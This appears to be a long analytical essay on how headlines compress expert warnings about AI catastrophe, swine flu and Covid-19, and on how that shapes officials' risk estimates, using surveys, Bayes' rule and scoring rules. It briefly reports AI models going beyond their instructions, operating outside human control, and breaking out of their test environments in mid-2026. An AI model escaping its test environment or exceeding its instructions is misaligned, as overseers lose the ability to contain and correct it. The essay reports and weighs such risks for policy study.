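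A month later, in his speech of 26 October, Rishi Sunak mentioned the low likelihood and the disagreement among experts, both of which the City A.M. and Journal headlines about the GO-Science paper omitted. He left out the paper's three conditions, but a listener would have come away with a lower and more accurate estimate of the probability than someone who had read only those headlines. He also announced a new institute to test AI models and said that the UK would not rush to regulate. A different government could have accepted the same description of the risk and chosen stricter rules.

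Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, openly strengthened the extinction statement in a House of Lords debate in January 2026. He quoted its claim that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", then said that in his opinion it should be "*the* global priority", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He had thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech. Readers of the transcript could tell the experts' claim from his own, but a headline writer could easily merge them.

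At the July 2026 launch, Guterres said that the UN panel was "clear-eyed about the harm artificial intelligence can cause", but he left out the tail risk, mentioning neither catastrophe nor extinction. He told governments "Do not wait" and said that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have.

The UN chief kept one important qualification by calling the report preliminary. But he also said, "The science is here," which UN News quoted in its headline, *'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*. This could suggest that scientists had settled the main questions, although the panel's job includes recording their disagreements. The panel's co-chairs used stronger language about the danger. One of them, Maria Ressa, said that risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". "Too high" is a judgement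 about how much risk is acceptable, and a person could apply it to a 20% chance of extinction or a 0.1% chance.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, restored a condition after Coxon's warning. When Fortune asked him about it, he said that when people in AI labs were very worried, "you have to take that seriously", and that countries had to "harden and build" their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). The article's opening sentence connects this call with the claim that human extinction could happen within a decade.

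Further down, Narayan said he was much more focused on present risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that go beyond their instructions. He said the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". He gave no number, but he meant that several difficult steps would have to come first. The headline contains only the call for defences, so readers could think a minister was preparing for extinction.

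### Concern, stated probabilities and policy

The headline of Solender's article describes Congress as "gripped by AI panic", but much of the article is about inaction. Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that such extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them. The dramatic warning seems to have made this politician think the risk was lower, or at least think less of the source.

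The alarmed politicians wanted different things. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. None of the politicians Solender quotes gave a probability, although Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a large part of the news. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, includes Hubinger's figure with its time frame and similar calls for action, but no lawmaker's own estimate. President Trump said he had no such concerns. According to Ahmed, he was worried about losing the AI race to China.

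The British government also expressed concern without supporting a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two weeks later, Narayan said he took the warnings seriously. A minister can consistently think that a danger is real and that a ban would be ineffective or too costly.

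Counts of politicians' statements measure the concern they express publicly. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 members of the next Senate (42%) and 120 members of the next House (just over a quarter) who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Claude, an AI model, assigned the first grades, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives. One senator earned the top grade partly for saying that frontier AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today", which is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe. Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* had also used AI to grade members of Congress in January, but with a different method, so comparing the two counts would not show how much opinion had changed.

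Other surveys asked about general attitudes or policy. In June 2023, 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. Neither result shows how likely MPs or aides think a catastrophe is.

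Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) give probabilities in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the specialists, 87% were serving or had served in the US government.

| Event | Estimates |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
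| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents gave a chance below 1% |

The specialists clearly did not equate losing control of AI with extinction. "Outside human control" could describe a single AI agent that ignores its instructions for a few hours. A headline that presented the 33% as the chance of a disaster would therefore be badly wrong, even though both figures come from the same survey.

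The sample is not typical of officials. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Friedman's results are also a reason to be cautious about security officials' estimates, though they don't show whether these numbers are too high or too low.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked what risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about the chance of a catastrophe. Among them, 45% put the risk above their limit, 16% in the same range, and 39% below it. The executive summary correctly reports that 61% "of those who answered both questions" put the risk at or above their limit.

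The foreword shortens this to "a majority of respondents", but 61% of 56 is about 34 people, or 31% of the 111 who took part. The discussion of the findings goes further and states that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, although only about 25 people gave answers that implied this. An official who read the foreword but not the results would get a stronger claim than the data support, even before any journalist reported it.

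No published study seems to have asked officials to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after they saw news coverage of one. The closest is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public attention to AI rose sharply.

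| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |

Support for regulation grew most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. Hatz and colleagues could not separate the effect of news coverage from the effects of using ChatGPT or anything else that happened that year. They also asked whether AI's impact would be good or bad, so the results don't distinguish growing worry about jobs from growing worry about extinction.

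A better comparison may still be possible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected the specialists' answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, finishing less than two months before Coxon's post. Asking the same specialists the same questions again would show whether their estimates had changed. Attributing any change to headlines would be harder, because several incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments also became public that July and August.

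## When a shortened warning helps or harms judgement

Probability theory can show when a shortened warning should improve or worsen an official's judgement. Two epidemics provide a partial test. In both, experts published an alarming figure, news coverage shortened the warning, and the approximate death toll is now known.

### What a careful reader can learn from a headline

Suppose an official is waiting for an expert report on AI. She trusts the experts and thinks they are equally likely to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% or 5%. Until she reads the report, her best estimate is the average, 2.55%. After reading it, she would adopt whichever figure it gives.

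Instead she sees the headline "AI could cause catastrophe, experts warn". If editors would have put that headline on either report, it doesn't help her tell which one the experts wrote, so she should stay at 2.55%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence should change a belief only when it is more likely under one possibility than another. A less careful reader might take "could" to mean a substantial chance and jump to 30%, which is too high whichever report the experts wrote.

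The headline would be more useful if editors were more selective. If they used it for every 1-in-20 report but only half of the 1-in-1,000 reports, the report behind the headline would be twice as likely to be a 1-in-20 report as a 1-in-1,000 one, and the official should raise her estimate to about 3.4% (two-thirds of 5% plus one-third of 0.1%). Real editors don't seem very selective, since they wrote about human extinction both when the Lancet commission gave chances of 0.4% and 3% and when Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10%.

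A colleague who had never thought about the risk, and so treated it as zero, could learn more from the same headline, because he would discover that experts take the danger seriously. Raising his estimate from zero to 2.55% would bring it closer to the truth if the real risk was 5%, but move it further away if the real risk was 0.1%.

### Two ways to score a wrong belief

Comparing an exaggerated belief with a complacent one requires a rule for how much each error counts. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman used to test NATO officials. Another is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

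On average, people do best on either score by stating the true probability, so a wrong belief adds an avoidable loss. If the true probability is *q* and someone believes it is *p*, the average extra loss is:

Brier: (*p* − *q*)²

Logarithmic: *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The table applies these formulas to a true risk of 5%.

| Belief | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
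|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.063 | 0.20 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.26 |

Under the Brier score, the exaggerated belief of 30% is about 25 times as bad as the complacent belief of 0.01%, but under the logarithmic score the complacent belief is somewhat worse. The Brier score depends on the gap in percentage points, which is 25 for the exaggerated belief and about 5 for the complacent one. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to ratios, and 30% is six times too high while 0.01% is 500 times too low.

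Which of these two beliefs scores better depends on the true risk. The complacent belief does better on the logarithmic score when the true risk is below about 4.3%, and on the Brier score when it is below about 15%. If the true risk of an AI catastrophe were 1%, a belief of 30% would be the worse mistake on both scores.

In practice, nobody can use forecasting accuracy scores to find out who is right about extinction. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain one reason in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but confirming this with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using logarithmic scores, or about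 a trillion using Brier scores.

Underestimating a tail risk is much easier to detect than overestimating it. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters with only a rough idea of a tail risk have an incentive to state a number near the top of their range. If so, some estimates are too high before any editor sees them.

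### When a wrong belief changes a decision

A wrong estimate does practical harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, the disaster would cost *L*, and the precaution lowers the chance of the disaster by *r*. On average the precaution saves *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when *r* is greater than *C*/*L*. The table below assumes that the true risk is 5% and that the precaution would remove all of it.

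| Cost of precaution as a share of the loss (*C*/*L*) | Official who believes 30% | Official who believes 0.01% | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Acts | Acts | Act |
| 1% | Acts | Does nothing | Act |
| 10% | Acts | Does nothing | Do nothing |
| 40% | Does nothing | Does nothing | Do nothing |

The exaggeration makes no difference for the cheapest and the most expensive precautions. At 1%, it corrects neglect by leading the official to do the right thing for the wrong reason, but at 10% it wastes money. Whether an alarming headline helps therefore depends partly on which precautions are under discussion when it appears.

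Exaggeration can also do harm when a precaution is worth its cost, because governments can't pay for everything. Suppose a ministry has £100 million to spend on one of two projects. An AI safety project would cut the risk of a £50 billion loss by a tenth. At the true risk of 5%, this would save £250 million on average. A flood barrier would save £600 million. A minister who believes the AI risk is 30% will expect the safety project to save £1.5 billion and choose it, giving up £350 million in expected savings.

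Calculations like these stop being useful if people consider the loss almost unlimited, as some do for extinction because it would also prevent all future lives. *C*/*L* is then close to zero, so even a one-in-a-billion risk could justify nearly any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. For someone who reasons this way, it hardly matters if a headline exaggerates a nonzero probability.

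### Arguments that short warnings do harm

One objection is that a number in a headline can make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. They can count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as scientists do for large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no such theory covers technology and politics. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

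Their main evidence is the 2022 tournament that produced the Lancet commission's figures. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The medians, 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters, don't show most of this disagreement.

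The objection is partly about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't an adequate one. This matters most when a policy places a heavy and uneven burden on people, as with limits on the open release of AI models.

Officials may also misjudge a number that reaches them unchanged. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

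Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy. According to the EA Forum's summary of her post, forecasts also show who consistently predicts AI progress well, and they can complement other tools such as scenario planning. These are good reasons to ask for forecasts of AI progress, but weaker reasons to trust the same people about extinction, since success with one kind of question may not carry over to the other.

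Governments can't avoid acting on probabilities. If ministers weigh costs and benefits and reject a precaution that costs a thousandth of the possible loss, they are assuming that it would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. Refusing to state a number leaves that assumption unexamined. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows why the past is little help in choosing a number. Extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only existing technology.

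If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, leaving the probability estimate out of a headline does little damage, because it was never reliable. They praised the 22-word extinction statement for being blunt, though they strongly disagreed with it. Headlines also nearly always omit the experts' reasoning and the extent of their disagreement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a more serious loss.

Critics also fear that alarming warnings will produce rash rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development. They think such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, replied there that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor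 want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies should also work if the risk is high.

People may also stop listening to officials whose warnings seem not to come true. Dame Deirdre Hine, the doctor who reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, explained in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010) that governments in a fast-moving emergency risk accusations of failing to protect the public if they sound too calm, and of "crying wolf" if they sound too alarmed.

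### Arguments that short warnings help

The main argument for a blunt warning is that people do nothing about a risk they have never noticed. A minister who assumes the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero won't ask for a briefing or read the careful paragraph on page 40. The first precaution is usually to find out more, which takes a few hours of officials' time. Since *C* is tiny compared with *L*, asking for the full report is sensible whether the minister believes the risk is 0.1% or 30%.

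An exaggerated headline would then do little damage if the minister went on to read the report. But the Paris climate negotiators kept much of their original opinion after seeing the forecasts, so a minister might not entirely give up a first impression of 30%. Attention to one risk also leaves less for others. Governments have to prioritise, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and they give little attention to the risk of an alien invasion.

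Waiting for better evidence can also be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that with existential risks, "it may be too late" by the time there is concrete evidence. Mark Fielder, a microbiologist at Kingston University, used similar reasoning to defend the British response to swine flu. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the independent review into the response* that officials had to react strongly because they had little idea at first how serious the infection would be.

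This argument is strongest when a precaution imposes little burden or is easy to reverse once more is known. A warning that leads to a permanent ban needs much more evidence behind it than one that leads to six months of extra testing.

### Swine flu in 2009

On 16 July 2009, England's chief medical officer cited 65,000 deaths from swine flu as a reasonable worst case. Ten people in the UK had died by 6 July. By the following March, known deaths had reached 457, so the planning figure was about 142 times the eventual toll.

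According to Hine, the chief medical officer took great care to explain that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning, not a prediction. Some journalists reported this accurately, and she considered the vast majority of coverage of the outbreak highly responsible. But many headlines presented the figure in "somewhat alarmist terms", and the impression spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

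The government shared responsibility with editors. It had published no other figure for how the pandemic might develop, so reporters had no more likely number to print beside the worst one. It also gave no probability for the worst case. Some of the people Hine interviewed complained that planners had chosen a pessimistic value for every part of the calculation, which made the combined result extremely unlikely.

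A British risk assessment published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) assumes that up to half the population has symptoms and that up to 2.5% of those people die. In a country of 60 million, this means 30 million people ill and 750,000 deaths. Its writers warned that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that both were relatively unlikely to be so high at once, but they still recommended the total for national planning. A headline writer who printed only "750,000" would leave out their doubts about the figure.

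Headlines about the 65,000 figure can't explain the government's largest decision, because ministers made the key choice about how much vaccine to buy on 11 May, more than two months before the figure came out. Three days later, the health secretary told Parliament that the UK intended to get enough for everyone, and ministers confirmed that plan on 17 June. The country later ordered 90 million doses of one company's vaccine and took just under 35 million.

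Any overreaction in the purchase therefore came from people who had access to the full planning documents. Hine noticed that when information is missing in an emergency, people tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. She advised ministers to choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while remaining ready to change course.

Whether the government spent too much is harder to judge. Williams (2010), in Public Finance magazine, put the total cost at £1.2 billion, of which £654.75 million had gone on preparations before the outbreak. Hine noted that the worst case in the country's plans at that time was 750,000 additional deaths. If society would pay £1 million to prevent one death, the worst case would be a loss of £750 billion, and *C*/*L* for the preparations would be about 0.09%. The preparations would just about be worth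 the money if such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening and they could prevent a tenth of the deaths.

Someone who believed the chance was 10% would have made the same decision, so exaggeration would have done no harm there. Hine concluded that the preparations were good value, since vaccination is cheap compared with the lives it saves, and that the response as a whole was proportionate. But StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* describes sharp criticism of the government for overreacting and frightening the public over a fairly mild disease.

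There is little evidence that the 65,000 figure damaged trust at the time. Hine wrote that the gap between the warnings and what people could see around them "could have risked" the government's credibility, but didn't show that it had. Polling for the health department found that people were very satisfied with the amount of information available, and few doctors or politicians publicly objected to the response.

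The low death toll may have misled people in the other direction. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* describes an estimate of the years of life lost, which counts the death of a child more heavily than that of a very old person. By this measure, swine flu fell between an ordinary flu year and the 1968 pandemic, because it killed relatively many young people. Someone who remembered only that the 65,000 deaths never happened would underestimate how serious the disease was.

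Hine recommended that the government regularly publish its best estimates of spread and deaths, to draw attention away from very unlikely events. Once modellers had enough data, their forecasts for the second wave had been very accurate, but the government never used them in public. She also urged the government to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case", which people easily misunderstood. Officials kept the phrase in the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*, and the government still uses it for planning in 2026.

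### Covid-19 in 2020

The best-known Covid forecast came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. They called this condition "unlikely" and thought people would very likely change their behaviour even without government orders.

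Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade magazine, announced 2.2 million predicted deaths in its headline but mentioned only in the article that the figure assumed no action. Someone who read only the headline would have mistaken the figure for a forecast.

Unlike the 65,000, the unmitigated figure directly helped ministers decide, because they had to know what would happen if they did nothing. Ferguson and colleagues compared it with the expected results of milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting people over 70. They estimated that the best combination would halve deaths, but that hundreds of thousands of people would still die and demand for critical care would be eight times higher than hospitals could meet. They therefore recommended much stricter measures for countries that could manage them.

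The number was not an outlier either. Researchers at LSHTM, a public health university in London, used a separate model and estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths if nothing was done to slow the epidemic.

The eventual death toll can't show whether the forecast of 510,000 deaths was right. The UK recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). But those deaths happened over almost four years, with lockdowns and later vaccines, so the forecast's condition was never met. Someone who saw only the number might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the researchers had exaggerated by a factor of two.

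A successful warning can therefore look like a false one. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate that lockdowns and other measures had prevented 470,000 deaths in the UK by 4 May 2020. That figure also came from Imperial researchers and depends on a model, since nobody could observe the same epidemic without the measures. If governments ever prevent an AI catastrophe, they will have the same difficulty proving it would have happened.

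The weeks before the Imperial forecast are the best evidence of the danger of neglect. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four of the UK's governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, with very many deaths. Officials had this figure along with the usual cautions about worst cases, but the governments still failed to act quickly enough, and the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

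Boris Johnson, then prime minister, described this period to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 29 January, the government's emergency committee discussed a possible pandemic reaching the UK. The note in Johnson's box the next day was mostly about evacuating British citizens from Wuhan. The inquiry's lawyer told him that a worst case of about 800,000 deaths was already circulating in government, and Johnson said he had not seen that figure. So the official route did not give him the most important number, even though it has more room for detail than a headline.

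Johnson also recalled that the virus was not yet a big political subject. At the end of January and the beginning of February, nobody asked him about it at Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which MPs can raise any subject. More alarming headlines might have prompted such questions, but they would not necessarily have persuaded ministers and officials to believe the forecasts. Johnson thought disbelief was the main problem. He said that if they had thought through the forecasts "and we'd believed them", they might have acted differently.

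The number of deaths caused by the delay is uncertain. The inquiry stated in its report's summary that "modelling has established" that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation raised this sentence with the inquiry in February 2026, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah described the regulator's concern as being that the sentence expressed too much certainty about a model's results, and noted that the regulator did not dispute the inquiry's conclusions.

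Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson go further in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), where they accuse the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact. Even if they are right about the 23,000, ministers could still have been wrong to wait, since preparing earlier would have been worthwhile even if it saved far fewer lives. But the inquiry, which was examining a failure to take a risk seriously, had dropped a hedge from its own summary.

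### After a false alarm

Past warnings seem to have influenced how Johnson judged Covid. According to notes of a meeting on 4 February 2020, he was sceptical about the possible number of deaths and pointed out that experts had also given high figures for swine flu and BSE, the cattle disease that can infect people. Johnson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he didn't remember saying this, but did remember the "immense destruction" that the BSE scare had caused to farming.

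Johnson suggested that much of Whitehall had thought the same way. He said their "default mindset" was probably the memory of SARS, MERS and swine flu, which had done relatively little harm in the UK. His testimony fits the theory that false alarms make officials complacent, but it is weak evidence. He was explaining his own government's failure nearly four years later, and the limited harm from those diseases might have made officials just as complacent even if nobody had issued alarming figures about them.

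Shortened warnings could make reasonable estimates look like mistakes. Suppose a minister hears ten separate warnings over several years, each about a disaster with a 5% chance. The chance that none of the ten happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so if none did, the minister would have no reason to distrust the experts. But if the headlines omitted the 5% and the minister assumed 30% each time, the chance of no disasters would seem to be only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the minister would reasonably conclude that experts exaggerate.

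He might then divide every new estimate by six. This would lower his reading of the next vague headline from 30% to 5%, which happens to be correct. But if he did the same to a report that clearly stated 5%, he would put the risk at 0.8%. The most careful experts would lose credibility with him because of wording they never used.

AI warnings that name a year could have this effect soon. If the world reaches January 2031 safely, many people will remember headlines about AI killing everyone by 2030 and conclude that the researchers were wrong. But if the researchers had estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe, they too considered survival likely.
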